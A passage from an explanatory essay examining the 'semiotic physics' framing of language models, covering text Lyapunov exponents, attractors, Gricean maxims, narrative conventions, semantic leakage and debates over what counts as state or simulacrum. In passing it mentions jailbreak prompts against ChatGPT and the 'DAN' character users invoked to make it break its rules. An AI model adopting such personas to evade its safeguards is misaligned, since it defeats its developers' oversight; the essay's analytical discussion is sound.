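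Now suppose the same two texts run to 500 tokens and end up 0.50 apart. The formula gives $\ln(25)/500$, or 0.0064, about an eighth of the first estimate. The model is the same, but embedding distances have a maximum, and two stories about different things can't get much further apart however long they go on. Physicists have the same problem with the pendulum, because its arms have a fixed length. Mathiesen and Cvitanović say that the formula works for long "but not too long" times, and that a longer calculation requires rescaling the distance. In effect, whenever the second pendulum gets too far from the first, the calculation moves it back close to the first, keeping the direction of the separation, and adds up the logarithms from each stretch.

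Nobody can do that with a text. The smallest possible change is one token, and there may be no sentence that differs only slightly from another in the required direction. This also affects the definition. Jan K required the neighboring trajectory to be "sufficiently" close, but there are only finitely many texts of a given length, so there is a smallest distance between those that differ in meaning, and no neighbors to compare below it. An exponent for text therefore has to be stated for a particular size of change, such as one replaced word, and it may well differ for other sizes.

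Random draws are a further complication, which one can handle by setting the temperature to zero or by using the same sequence of random numbers in both runs. In the toy model, the two texts might be "yes yes" and "no yes". If the next random number is 0.5, the first text gets another "yes" and the second gets "no", so they diverge. If the number is 0.2, both get "yes". Both then end in "yes yes", so the same row of the table applies to both, and with the same random numbers they will have the same continuation forever.

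That case shows a problem with Jan K's informal description of the exponent as how fast a model "loses track of" its input. If a model stops using its prompt, texts from different prompts become alike and the exponent is negative. In a chaotic system, by contrast, small details of the starting point continue to matter, and the observer loses track. The description fits the physics only if it means that an observer can no longer recognize the original topic.

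### The news, Shakespeare and a random seed

Jan K added the beginning of a Shakespeare poem to his comparison of the seed story with the news opening, "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock". He gave the poem the lowest exponent of the three texts.

The ranking is plausible. A famous poem occurs many times in the training data, so a model has probably memorized it and will continue it correctly even if the prompt has a modern spelling or a missing comma. The news opening almost guarantees the word "news", followed by a greeting or a headline, but it doesn't determine whether the headline is about a flood or an election. The exponent would therefore probably be low for the first few words and higher after that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chaos* explains that in practice scientists use an average of exponents for finite stretches of time. A single number for a news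 broadcast would likewise be an average over formulaic and less predictable passages.

The examples also mix unpredictability with sensitivity to small changes in the preceding text. A toy model that gives each of its three tokens a probability of one third, whatever the text, is as unpredictable as a three-token model can be. But with the same random numbers, it produces the same continuation from every prompt, so it isn't sensitive at all. To support the ranking, one would have to compare the continuations of many slightly altered versions of each prompt. Showing that the next word of a poem is more predictable than the next word of a story would not be enough.

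### Attractor, chaotic and absorbing sequences

Jan K defined two kinds of sequence by the sign of the exponent. A sequence is an attractor, relative to a given trajectory, if the exponent is negative and a further formal condition holds. Similar contexts then lead to very similar completions. A sequence is chaotic if the exponent is positive, so similar contexts can lead to very different completions.

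His examples of attractors were paraphrased instructions, ChatGPT's stock reply to people trying to trick it, and stories that keep returning to a wedding party. The first matches the definition most closely. "Summarize this article" and "Give me a summary of this article" are close together, and the answers to them should be too. One could test this by writing fifty versions of an instruction, generating an answer to each at temperature zero, and checking whether the answers are closer together than the instructions.

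A negative exponent shows only that a text's close neighbors converge, but the ChatGPT example involves very different prompts. People who try to get around a chatbot's rules use prompts ranging from fairy tales to fake computer code. If these all lead to the same reply, the reply has a large basin, which is the ordinary meaning of an attractor. To measure the basin, one would have to sample very different prompts and count how many end in the same reply. The stock reply may also come from ChatGPT's training as an assistant and have no counterpart in a base model.

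As examples of chaotic sequences, Jan K listed prophecies, the branching texts in Loom, and the story from a random seed. He didn't explain the prophecies. Perhaps he meant that a small change in what an oracle foretells early in a story changes the whole plot. The Loom branches don't fit his definition because they come from different random draws, but the seed story does. One could test it by changing a single digit of the seed and recording the distance between the two stories after every token. If the distance grows by a constant factor, one can report an exponent. If the stories are unrelated from the first sentence, the distance has jumped to its maximum, which is extreme sensitivity, but an exponential rate doesn't describe it well.

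Even a clearly positive Lyapunov exponent would not establish chaos in the sense common in physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exponential divergence as one of three conditions that much of the literature assumes. The other two are that trajectories stay within a bounded region, through some mechanism that stretches and folds them, and that some of them never repeat. At temperature zero, a model with a finite window always repeats eventually, because the number of possible windows is finite and the same window always leads to the same continuation. With $10^{4814}$ windows, the repetition could take too long to observe, and a double pendulum simulated on a digital computer also repeats eventually. "Chaotic" is therefore slightly wrong for text, but it is still worth asking how sensitive a text is to small changes.

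An absorbing sequence is one that the system can't easily escape. Jan K's examples were a prompt that repeats one token many times and the run of imitation coin flips. The toy model also tends to repeat itself. After "yes yes", the chance that the next ten tokens are all "yes" is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and on average the model writes "yes" nine more times before something else appears. To test a real model, one would repeat a token five, ten or a hundred times in the prompt and record the probability that it comes next. The loop ends fairly soon if that probability stays at 0.9, but it may never end if the probability climbs toward 1 fast enough.

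The word "easily" is necessary because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Jan K noted that even weak models usually leave some probability for breaking out of a loop. He also allowed for semantic loops, in which the words keep changing but the subject doesn't. Counting repeated tokens would miss those, so one would have to check whether the embeddings stay within a small region.

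### From definitions to results

Jan K suggested the basic method for all of these measurements in a footnote: run the model many times from the same starting point, with different random seeds, different sampling methods or small changes, and estimate the exponents from the results. This is a Monte Carlo method, which replaces a calculation too large to do exactly with an average over random samples. The post includes no exponents computed this way. The program was workable, though, and *Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, from late 2025, reports convergence when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output and divergence when it alternates between summarizing and negating.

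He also expected theorems from dynamical systems theory to carry over to text, and named the Poincaré recurrence theorem and the Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser theorem. The first is about systems such as a gas in a sealed box, which almost always eventually return arbitrarily close to where they started. Similarly, if sampling continues forever and every token always has some probability, every possible window of text eventually comes up again. This follows from elementary probability theory, and the waiting times are too long for it to be of practical use. The second theorem is about systems like the planets, whose orbits would be perfectly regular if the planets didn't pull slightly on each other. It depends on a mathematical structure connected with the conservation of energy. Jan K named no conserved quantity for text, and without one the theorem doesn't apply.

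Jan K conceded that none of this could yet answer the three questions in detail, but his sketch of a mature theory went beyond the attractor landscape. He suggested that certain parts of the prompt might create attractors through the conventions of conversation and storytelling, and that developers might eventually adjust probabilities in training to strengthen or weaken a model's tendencies while keeping its simulator properties intact.

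In a later forum comment, posting as Jan, Kirchner wrote that the simulator view is productive for base models but "really struggles" to describe what further training does to them. He and janus had discussed whether such training only strengthens some parts of the base model and weakens others, in which case the theory would still apply almost unchanged. He now thought that a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, creates new mechanisms in the network.

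Explaining text by an attractor landscape can also be circular. Jan K admitted that new vocabulary with no mathematics behind it "just begs the question", and metasemi's *a note on semiotic physics* likewise calls the analogy with physics "a prompt, not a theory". If the only way to find out that midnight phone calls are an attractor is to run the model and see many of them, then "attractor" is only another name for the calls and can't explain them. The landscape would begin to explain them if someone could map it from one set of prompts and use the map to predict where a new prompt leads before running it. The seminar series didn't go on to draw such a map. Jan K announced that the series would not dwell on semiotic physics for long, and that the next post would take up another framework, "evidential simulations", about what kind of thing a simulation is.

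## Observing outputs and naming their regularities: story conventions as laws

The seminar's definitions name patterns in text, but someone still has to find those patterns. In the explanatory note, metasemi proposed finding them by observation, as a naturalist watches owls to learn what they eat. A student of language models would run a model for many tokens, watch what it writes, and work out which "forces and laws" could produce that text.

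metasemi meant this to go alongside the study of the training data and of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The reason for watching outputs as well is that the interesting things are large. Stars and snails consist of particles, and stories and characters consist of tokens. A character can last for hundreds or thousands of turns of the autoregressive loop, so nobody will find one in a single prediction.

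### Would a perfect simulation turn it into ordinary physics?

janus had asked what a predictor would become with unlimited modeling power. Perhaps the best way to predict an author is to simulate the author's brain, atom by atom, in which case the laws of text would seem to be the laws of physics after all.

Jan K gave arguments for and against language models learning the Schrödinger equation. Even a false or fictional text comes from a mind that obeys the equation, so a model that reproduced it should get the lowest possible loss. But the equation needs a quantum state to start from, and the model gets only a page of text. The model would have to consider every physical state that could have led to that page, run each one forward, and average over the next words they produce. This would take far too much computation, so he expected models to take shortcuts for at least the next 2 to 10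 years.

metasemi's argument doesn't depend on the cost. Suppose someone hands you a huge collection of texts and won't tell you whether people or a perfect simulator wrote them. One of the texts is a letter that opens with an apology. If a person wrote it, the Schrödinger equation applies to the writer's brain but is useless as an explanation. A better one is that the writer forgot a birthday and wants forgiveness. If the simulator works by reproducing human thought in detail, that explanation is available for the simulator's letter too. metasemi concluded that semiotic physics would converge with human semantics, the study of what people mean by their words, and not with physics.

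This is right about levels of explanation, but it assumes that the simulator reproduces human thought. metasemi acknowledged this and offered it as a hypothesis to test. A predictor that matched the texts in some other way would still write about people who want forgiveness, but their wish would no longer explain how the letter came about. Meaning also can't explain some features of text. A diary might break off mid-sentence because a blood clot gave its author a stroke, and a perfect predictor would give such endings the right probability.

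If a perfect simulator follows only the laws of human writing, semiotic physics would have nothing of its own to study in such a simulator. Any regularity specific to models has to come from the ways they differ from human writers, so a test of a proposed law should compare the model with people as well as with chance.

### Grice's maxims and the two wine bottles

Jan K listed several candidate laws with examples but reported no tests of them. Researchers outside the group have since run experiments relevant to most of the laws.

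The first candidate laws come from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context affects meaning. Someone who says "I'm cold" probably wants you to close the window. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences in 1975 with maxims that speakers normally follow: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more (quantity), don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

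Jan K predicted that if a prompt mentions two bottles of wine on a table, the model is unlikely to write later that there are three. The prompt would still be strictly true with three bottles, but a speaker who could see the third would normally have mentioned it. Similarly, if a trusted friend in the prompt says that it's raining, the model probably won't go on to write that it isn't. He considered these laws rules of thumb, with exceptions such as the speech of a con artist, who benefits from being unclear.

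The prediction about the bottles is plausible, but a model that just repeats numbers from its prompt would also fulfill it. A better test would compare "two bottles" with "at least two bottles". Both phrases are consistent with a third bottle, but only the first suggests that there isn't one. A model that follows the maxim should mention a third bottle more often after "at least two bottles".

In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the maxims on base models. They adapted a test for children into 2,250 short dialogues, each with a question and two answers, one of which breaks a maxim. The dialogues fall into five categories, including politeness, which Grice had discussed separately. A model passes an item if it gives the better answer a higher length-adjusted probability, so guessing would score 0.50. The table shows the results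 for a GPT-2 model trained on at most 100 million tokens, for OLMo-1B, trained on 3 trillion, and for eight children aged about six or seven who took the original 25-item test in the 1990s.

| Maxim | An answer that breaks it | GPT-2 | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | Asked how you like your tea: "In a cup." | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Avoid redundancy | "My best friend is Peter. He wears clothes." | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
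| Be truthful | "I live on the moon." | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Be relevant | Asked which games you know: "I know your name." | 0.72 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Be polite | Asked about a dress: "I hate it." | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

OLMo-1B scored 0.79 overall, which supports a tendency with many exceptions, much like the one Jan K described. But the scores also reflect how common the words are. "I live on the moon" is an unlikely sentence whether or not a model has learned anything about honesty, while "in a cup" is a very common phrase. Askari and colleagues suspected that such familiarity caused errors in the smaller models.

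Larger base models can also explain some of what speakers imply. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models pairs of replies that mean roughly the same thing, such as a plain yes and a sarcastic one, and asked why a speaker would choose each. Another model graded the explanations out of 10. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and assistant-trained models generally got 8 or more. But Jan K's law is about how a model continues a text, and a model could explain a maxim well without following it.

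The wine bottles are a poor test because a habit of taking numbers literally would also produce the expected answer. In a price experiment from *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, the same habit would produce an answer unlike people's. Fred says that his new laptop cost 51 dollars. People suspected that he wasn't being literal, so they gave exactly 51 dollars a probability of only about 19% and spread the rest over prices such as 500 and 1,000 dollars. GPT-5.2 gave 51 dollars a probability of about 80%, and Gemini gave it 100%.

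Models also did worse on real conversation than on textbook cases. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected 271 implied meanings, each with a later remark that cancels it. For instance, "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speakers play golf near home, until one of them adds that the house is taking up their time. On examples from recorded phone conversations, people recognized the implied meaning 78% of the time and the best model 60%. People both recognized it and revised it after the later remark 72% of the time, and the best model 40%.

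The same models did very well on "some", which usually implies "not all". But when Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked only whether the implied statement was true, two models still got all of these items right. Those two models could have scored perfectly without inferring anything from what the speaker said. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests limited to "some" and "all" may overestimate what models can do, because other word pairs produce the inference less reliably.

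Grice's list also may not be the right one. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) describes programs that interpret a remark by working out which assumptions about conversation it breaks. Programs that used Grice's maxims matched human interpretations about as well as programs that used intuitive assumptions.

### Chekhov's gun

Anton Chekhov advised playwrights that a pistol on the wall in the first act should go off in a later one. Jan K treated this as similar to the maxim of relation and said that if a prompt introduces two bottles of wine, they should matter to the plot at some point. A prompt writer could use this to steer a story, for instance by adding an object that makes a quarrel between two characters more likely.

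The prediction is vague, because most of the hats and chairs in a novel never matter. One could test it by putting the bottles into half of a set of otherwise identical prompts and counting how often wine affects the plot. The same count for human stories would show whether the model follows the convention more or less strictly than people do.

In *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*, Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a related test. They extracted 629 pairs of a setup and its payoff from summaries of 148 books. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, for example, a boot disappears from Sir Henry's hotel room, and we later learn that the thief needed it to train the hound to follow Sir Henry's scent. They cut each summary off just before the payoff and had a model write the next sentence. Another model scored this sentence 1 if it implied the real payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral, and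 0 if it contradicted it.

Six assistant models averaged between 0.48 and 0.66. They often wrote a plausible sentence that ignored the setup. With a system that tracks open setups, the averages rose to between 0.78 and 0.94. But this system puts the payoff into the model's instructions, so the improvement mainly shows that models can write a payoff when told what it is. The test is also stricter than Chekhov's rule, because a model that found a different use for the missing boot would have followed the rule and still lost points.

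In a second experiment, models read the summaries one sentence at a time and had to say when the payoff had arrived. GPT-4.1-mini got within three sentences of the right place in 58% of cases. It announced the payoff too early 235 times and too late 17 times. So this model connected setups with payoffs, but it often treated a hint or a preparation as the payoff.

### Tragedy and the alignment researchers

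Jan K thought that dramatic tension and tragedy could work against attempts to steer a story. In his example, someone writes a prompt about a group of brilliant, determined alignment researchers, hoping that the model will continue with a working solution to the alignment problem. But stories need obstacles, and brilliant people in tragedies tend to overlook something, so the model may write a solution with a hidden flaw that leads to a misaligned superintelligence.

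This is a useful warning for anyone who wants research from a base model, because a prompt that reads like the start of a novel may get a novel's ending. As a law, though, it has a serious problem, because it fits either outcome. If the researchers succeed, the story has fulfilled its setup, and if they fail, it is a tragedy. Physics also has opposing forces, but physicists can say how strong each one is. Jan K reported no comparable measurement, but one could generate a thousand continuations, count how many end in disaster, and then rewrite the prompt as a news report or a journal article to see whether the count falls.

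*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures tension in stories. At each sentence of a story, a model wrote 100 possible endings, and a second model judged how many of them missed what actually happened. The average share of misses was 0.765 for stories from *The New Yorker*, 0.693 and 0.656 for two collections of amateur fiction, and 0.630 for stories by ten leading models. The gap between *The New Yorker* and the models was much larger in the last fifth of the stories, where the shares were 0.607 and 0.215.

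On this measure, the tension in models' stories drops well before the end. Some of the difference may arise because a language model made the guesses, and language models may share habits that make each other's stories easier to predict. Five expert readers broadly agreed with the measure, but they rated only six stories. The results also come mostly from assistants, whose further training could have taught them to resolve stories early, so base models may behave differently.

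### The crud factor and displaced reference

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the fact that, in the study of people, everything correlates with everything else to some degree. Jan K expected this to be even worse in text, where things can also be connected by metaphor or loose association. Two wine bottles in a prompt make a dinner party more likely, but also a romantic date, a celebration, or a history of alcoholism. Changing one detail of a prompt therefore changes many other things unintentionally.

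Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found an extreme version of this and called it semantic leakage. When GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete a sentence about his job, it made him a school bus driver. The researchers wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant detail like this and paired each with a control prompt that left the detail out. They counted how often the answer to the first prompt was closer in meaning to the detail than the answer to the control. Without leakage, this would happen half the time. Across 13 models, it happened between 61% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the software that measured closeness.

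A model might be making a bad guess about the man's personality. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) ruled this out as the full explanation by giving the detail to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models tested still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

The effect extends to stereotypes. Models described a person as female 34.8% of the time when the prompt had the person walk past something that people associate with women, such as a cosmetics store, compared with 14.2% when the person walked down the street. In four base models, Chen and colleagues also measured how far the prompt shifted the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Walking past a store or other stereotyped thing shifted them 81% as much as using it did.

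Of the proposed story laws, the crud factor has the best experimental support. But both teams chose details with strong associations, so they showed that irrelevant details can affect a text, not that every detail affects everything. Jan K hoped that a few variables would carry most of the relevant information, so that anyone who knew them could ignore the rest. The koalas are a discouraging case, since knowing that they are Henry's interest should make them irrelevant to Michael's dinner but does not.

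Leakage also bears on displaced reference, the fact that a sign stands for something absent. A model has to predict what people do, but its input contains no brains, so Jan K argued that it must contain an interpreter that turns signs into meanings. If so, a text should follow what its words refer to, even when their literal meaning is different. But in one prompt, a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and stayed home injured the next day. GPT-4o only had to name the injured part of her body, and it answered with her ankle. Gonen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 complete a text in which someone gave a project the green light and invitations went out by mail the next day. It made the envelopes bright green. These selected examples show that an idiom's literal words can still influence the text that follows, but not that the models misunderstood the idioms.

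### Details that only sampling settles

The last candidate is gratuitous specification, in which random draws settle details, as with the Google employee's call at night. Jan K noted that this seems to violate Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, that everything happens for a reason. The principle still holds, because the details have a cause outside the story, the random number generator.

One can test this by asking a model to keep a secret. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model must secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Later, the user asks for the number. If the temperature is zero until that question, every run reaches it with the same text and the same internal state. If the answers then differ, the difference must come from sampling the answer, not from different numbers held since the start.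 The model may still favor 7 from the start, but it does so equally in every run.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem about models that see only the public conversation. Suppose a game of Hangman shows a blank followed by A and T, and the player guesses C. A host thinking of "cat" must say yes, and a host thinking of "bat" must say no. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities for its answer are the same. The researchers concluded that no such model can stick to one fixed word while the conversation leaves the word undetermined.

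This claim is too strong as stated. A model that plays "cat" in every game meets both conditions, and so does one that derives its word from the player's first message by a fixed rule. The proof establishes only that the secret can't differ between two games whose conversations are identical, which is enough to support gratuitous specification.

In the experiment, Baldelli and colleagues stopped games partway and copied the conversation, much as Loom's users branch a story. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether it was a different word that still fit. A consistent host would name one word and reject the others. Ordinary chat models of every size failed, and so did models with existing memory systems. Models became consistent when they could keep private notes and reread them on later turns. The notes are text too, so the word is settled once the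 model writes it there, even though the player can't see it.

An outcome may also depend on only a few draws. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes restarting a model many times from each point in a finished piece of reasoning and recording the final answers. The mix of answers hardly changes for long stretches, then shifts suddenly, sometimes after a single token. If stories behave the same way, a few words may decide whether the alignment researchers succeed, and the reason they failed would lie in the choice of those words.

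### The dispute over the name

Under metasemi's note, ejb, a PhD student in computational cognitive science, asked why anyone would call this "semiotic physics" instead of computational linguistics. A language model receives every kind of sign as text tokens, and the seminar's analyses never used the distinctions that set semiotics apart, such as the one between symbols, icons and indexes. Symbols get their meaning from convention, icons resemble what they stand for, and indexes are connected to what they stand for, as smoke is to fire. "Physics" seemed unnecessary too, since computational research on how languages evolve already used similar mathematics under its ordinary name.

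metasemi replied, calling the answer perhaps naive or an evasion, that the name refers to a level below linguistics, more like the study of firing neurons than the study of language. The particles are tokens, which the network represents as lists of numbers. metasemi admitted that people usually call such representations semantic, not semiotic.

That reply suits the seminar's mathematics of tokens better than the proposed laws. Grice's maxims belong to linguistics, and Jan K recommended linguistic research, especially pragmatics, as a source of laws. metasemi's own method also relies on observing finished text, whereas the counterpart of recording neurons would be recording activity inside the network. ejb similarly argued that most such work describes high-level behavior and so resembles linguistics more than neuroscience. But ejb came to see more sense in "semiotic" than in "physics", because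 models that take images can reason about diagrams, which are icons. Another commenter ignored the word "semiotic" and would have preferred "the complex dynamics of transformers", after the type of network that GPT models use.

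## Objections to the choice of state and to studying outputs alone

Jan K used "state" to mean a single token, and much of the seminar's mathematics depends on that choice. Several readers objected that the next token depends on the whole context, so the context must be the state. One of them reasoned that training has already fixed the network, so only the text in the window changes while a model writes, and any evolving state must be in that text.

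### Coin flips and the digits of pi

A mathematician in the comments illustrated the problem with two sequences. In the first, somebody tosses a coin and writes down each result as 1 or 0. The latest symbol shows which side is up, and the earlier ones add nothing because past tosses don't affect later ones. In the second, somebody is writing out the digits of pi and has reached 3.14159265358. The digit 5 occurs three times, and a different digit follows it each time (9, 3 and 8), so knowing that the latest digit is 5 isn't enough to predict the next one. One also has to know how far the writer has got, and only the earlier digits show that.

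Jan K's imitation coin is more like pi than like a real coin. Once the model has written the same result four or five times in a row, it tends to keep writing that result, so the next flip depends on the length of the current run.

A process has the Markov property if the present state makes the past irrelevant:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

The toy model with the tokens "yes", "no" and "maybe" isn't Markovian if $s_t$ is a single token, because the next token also depends on the one before $s_t$. A footnote in Jan K's post calls the transition rule "by definition Markovian", but the definition applies the rule to whole trajectories. The footnote is therefore correct only if the state is the whole trajectory, as the critics said. The notation is also inconsistent, since another footnote gives the rule two arguments, $h$ and $s$, perhaps left over from a version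 that kept the history separate from the state.

Jan K's usage would suit a much simpler model, such as one in Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which one reader noted had anticipated parts of the post. Shannon produced imitation English by choosing each word based only on the word before it, which gave "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". The latest word is the state of that process. Each pair of neighboring words is plausible, but the sentence as a whole is incoherent because earlier words have no influence on the next one.

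### Position and velocity

Jan K said that calling the token the state made the mathematics cleaner and matched his geometric intuitions. He compared text to systems that obey differential equations. In a first-order system, $F(x, \dot{x}) = 0$, the present value of $x$ determines how $x$ changes. In a second-order system, $F(x, \dot{x}, \ddot{x}) = 0$, the future also depends on the velocity $\dot{x}$, or as he put it, on the direction from which the system entered $x$. He still considered $x$ alone to be the state. In text, the earlier tokens would correspond to the velocity. He offered to concede if someone refuted the argument.

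The argument fails because physicists don't use the word that way. They call $x$ the position, and the state of a second-order system, such as a pendulum, is the position together with the velocity. The usual way to handle such a system is to treat the pair as one object:

$$\dot{x} = v, \qquad \dot{v} = f(x, v)$$

The pair $(x, v)$ then obeys a first-order equation. Similarly, if the next token of a text depends on the last $k$ tokens, the state is those $k$ tokens. For the toy model $k$ is 2, and for GPT-2 it is 1,024, the entire window. Jan K's analogy therefore leads to the critics' answer when it is carried through.

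Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning also need to define the state, since their formulas are about actions taken in states. *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* describes two conventions, neither of which makes a single token the state. In the first, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole completion. In the second, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token.

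But Jan K had a point about the mathematics. If the whole text is the state, there is only one route from "cat" to "cat and a dog", because the text records every step taken to reach it. He wanted to add up all the routes from "cat" to "dog", which is only interesting if many different texts can share an endpoint. Attractors raise the same difficulty, since a text that keeps growing can't return to an earlier state. The reader who first proposed treating the sequence as the state saw that a trajectory would then be a list of texts, each one token longer than the last, and wasn't sure such trajectories would be useful.

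Greenblatt had made a similar complaint about the simulator idea. Any random process has the Markov property if its state includes its whole history, so we learn nothing about a process by showing that it has the property. Lawrence Chan pointed out that the state is only about the last 4,000 tokens, the size of the context window, but agreed that the property was still uninteresting.

The simplest repair would be to call the token an observation rather than the state, which would leave the seminar's formulas unchanged. One can study how a pendulum gets from one position to another without claiming that position is all that matters. Another reader recommended symbolic dynamics, a branch of mathematics that works in this way. It divides a system's possible states into regions, gives each region a symbol, and studies the sequences of symbols the system produces.

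A useful state would hold more information than one token and less than the whole text. Two texts could count as the same state if each possible continuation is as likely after one as after the other. With a window of four tokens, the toy model has 121 possible texts but only seven states by this definition. One is the empty text. The other six differ in which of the three tokens came last and whether it has just appeared once or at least twice in a row. For a real model, exact matches would be rare, but grouping texts that approximately match might still give far fewer states than texts. Finding those groups would reveal something new about how the model works.

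Erik, a commenter who had also found errors in the propositions, hoped for something similar. He thought that a language model's rule looks unremarkable among all possible rules for tokens, apart from its uneven probabilities, but should be much simpler to write down in the "right" space of meanings. He didn't say what that space was. The sentence embeddings Jan K had in mind are unlikely to be it, because they discard details that the next token depends on.

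### The princess's dress

The mathematician also doubted that the whole text is the state of anything a reader would care about. Someone telling a story about a princess might imagine her in a blue dress but never mention the color. The color is part of the situation but isn't in the text. The mathematician therefore thought it was a mistake to call the text a state and suggested "rendering of a state" instead.

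The mathematician anticipated the reply that the text could stand in for the network's internal state, since it determines everything that happens inside the network, but thought this would cause errors in reasoning. For example, someone might forget that the correspondence holds only for a single model, because two models given the same story compute different things from it.

A model also differs from the human storyteller because it doesn't have to choose a color in advance. The mathematician compared this to a macrostate. A physicist who knows only the temperature and pressure of a gas knows which arrangements of its molecules are possible, but not which one is actual. Likewise, the story so far fits princesses in blue, white and red. If someone asks about the dress and the model answers "blue", that rules out the other colors but still leaves many shades of blue. The Hangman result of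 Baldelli and colleagues supports this account, because it implies that the secret can't differ between two identical conversations.

Now suppose the user mentions the princess's red dress. If the model works by ruling out possibilities, it ruled out red when it answered "blue", so no possibilities remain. Yet the model keeps writing. This case was the mathematician's main reason for doubting the simulator idea.

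The idea can still work when a text calls the princess's dress blue and later red, if the possibilities are kinds of document instead of kinds of princess. The text might be a story in which she changes for dinner, a story by a careless author, or a conversation in which one person misremembers the color and the other corrects the mistake. A model that predicts documents can weigh these possibilities and continue accordingly.

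But then the model is simulating an author or a conversation, and it is hard to say how much else it has to simulate. The mathematician's example was a book whose second half is gloomier because its author lost a day job and became depressed. To predict the gloom, the model might have to simulate the author's employer, and then the rest of the world. Many texts also don't follow a situation through time. Novels have flashbacks, textbooks mix stories with explanations, and a film on television stops for commercials. The mathematician wanted defenders of the simulator idea to work it out in detail for cases like these.

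The mathematician concluded that "GPT can act as a simulator" but that it would be false to say it is one. The word "simulator" fits when a model continues a record of coin flips or a single scene in a story, because the text follows a situation step by step. A bibliography doesn't follow an unfolding situation, though the model may predict its next token just as well.

janus, in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, had defended the word "is" by pointing out that a thing can belong to several types at once. GPT is an AI, a machine learning model, a simulator and a transformer, and the label "simulator" was never supposed to replace the others. Joe Collman worried about what people would infer from it. They might argue that GPT is a simulator, that simulators have some property, and that GPT therefore has it. Collman preferred to say that it is usually useful to think of GPT as a simulator,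 which is a reason to suspect that it has the property and then check. If the property is "has no goals of its own", the difference matters a good deal, since the first argument makes an experiment look unnecessary. Collman added that if "simulator" implies nothing about the mechanism, the label doesn't get us very far.

The mathematician's conclusion holds if a simulator has to move a situation forward. It doesn't apply to Charlie Steiner's reading, in which the text itself is the simulated world, because a text always moves forward by one token. But a world made only of tokens contains no princess. Steiner conceded this, writing that simulacra "don't exist purely in the text" and that he must have been sneaking in something else, features inferred from the text.

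### "Simulacra are Things"

The seminar's early draft, *semiotic physics*, states in a heading that simulacra are trajectories. The princess in a story would then be identical to a sequence of tokens that also includes the dragon's lines and a description of the weather. The published version says, more carefully, that a trajectory instantiates the simulacrum. One commenter still wanted a clearer distinction between the two, since the same character can appear in many texts and no single text portrays the character adequately.

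janus agreed and replied with a short text called "Simulacra are Things". Physically, janus wrote, simulacra are strings of text, but people usually mean a particular character. Suppose a model writes a scene with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, and then a scene without him. That simulacrum has ended, although the text continues.

janus proposed that simulacra are to a simulator what things are to physics. A person is a thing, and so are a part of a person, two people together, and the entire universe. A random collection of atoms from all over the universe is technically a thing too, but there is usually no reason to pay attention to it. People name the things that help them explain and predict what happens. The laws of physics don't require a room to contain three people instead of two, and a simulator likewise doesn't require the dress to be blue. As in *Simulators*,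 janus warned against attributing the properties of things to the laws behind them. A sarcastic character doesn't make the model sarcastic.

In the exchange that followed, Vladimir Nesov took the idea further by comparing a simulacrum to a phased array, a group of small antennas whose signals combine into one beam. Each antenna is a part of the array rather than a small copy of it. In the same way, a simulacrum is made up of all the tokens that a character influences, across every text where the character could appear. janus called this view coherent and "very Platonic", and noted that people use names in both ways. For instance, "DAN", a character that users invoked to get ChatGPT to break its rules, can refer to the character in one conversation or to the phenomenon across all of them.

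Nesov's version at least suggests a measurement. One could run a model on many pairs of prompts, one with the character and one without, and record where the token probabilities change.

"Simulacra are Things" is a good correction of the early draft, but it doesn't supply the missing state. An astronomer can calculate where the planets will be next from their masses, positions and velocities. A list of the characters in a story, with their moods and clothes, isn't enough to calculate the next word, which also depends on the language, the style, and whether the last sentence is finished. Also, janus gave no rule for dividing a text into things, and the division depends on what the reader finds useful.

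### A complicated rule

Erik also objected to the program more generally. Physics often has simple rules that produce complicated patterns, so it makes sense to run the rules and study what comes out. The rule of the Game of Life takes a few sentences, and nobody would guess from reading it that gliders exist. In a language model, the rule is extremely complicated, and Erik had the sense that the text it produces isn't much more complicated. If so, researchers should study the model instead of treating it as a black box and watching its trajectories.

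Comparing the size of GPT-3's rule with the size of its window supports the first half of this. The rule consists of 175 billion numbers, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The window holds 2,048 tokens from the same vocabulary as GPT-2's, so a full window contains at most about 4 kilobytes of information. The rule is nearly 90 million times as large as a full window.

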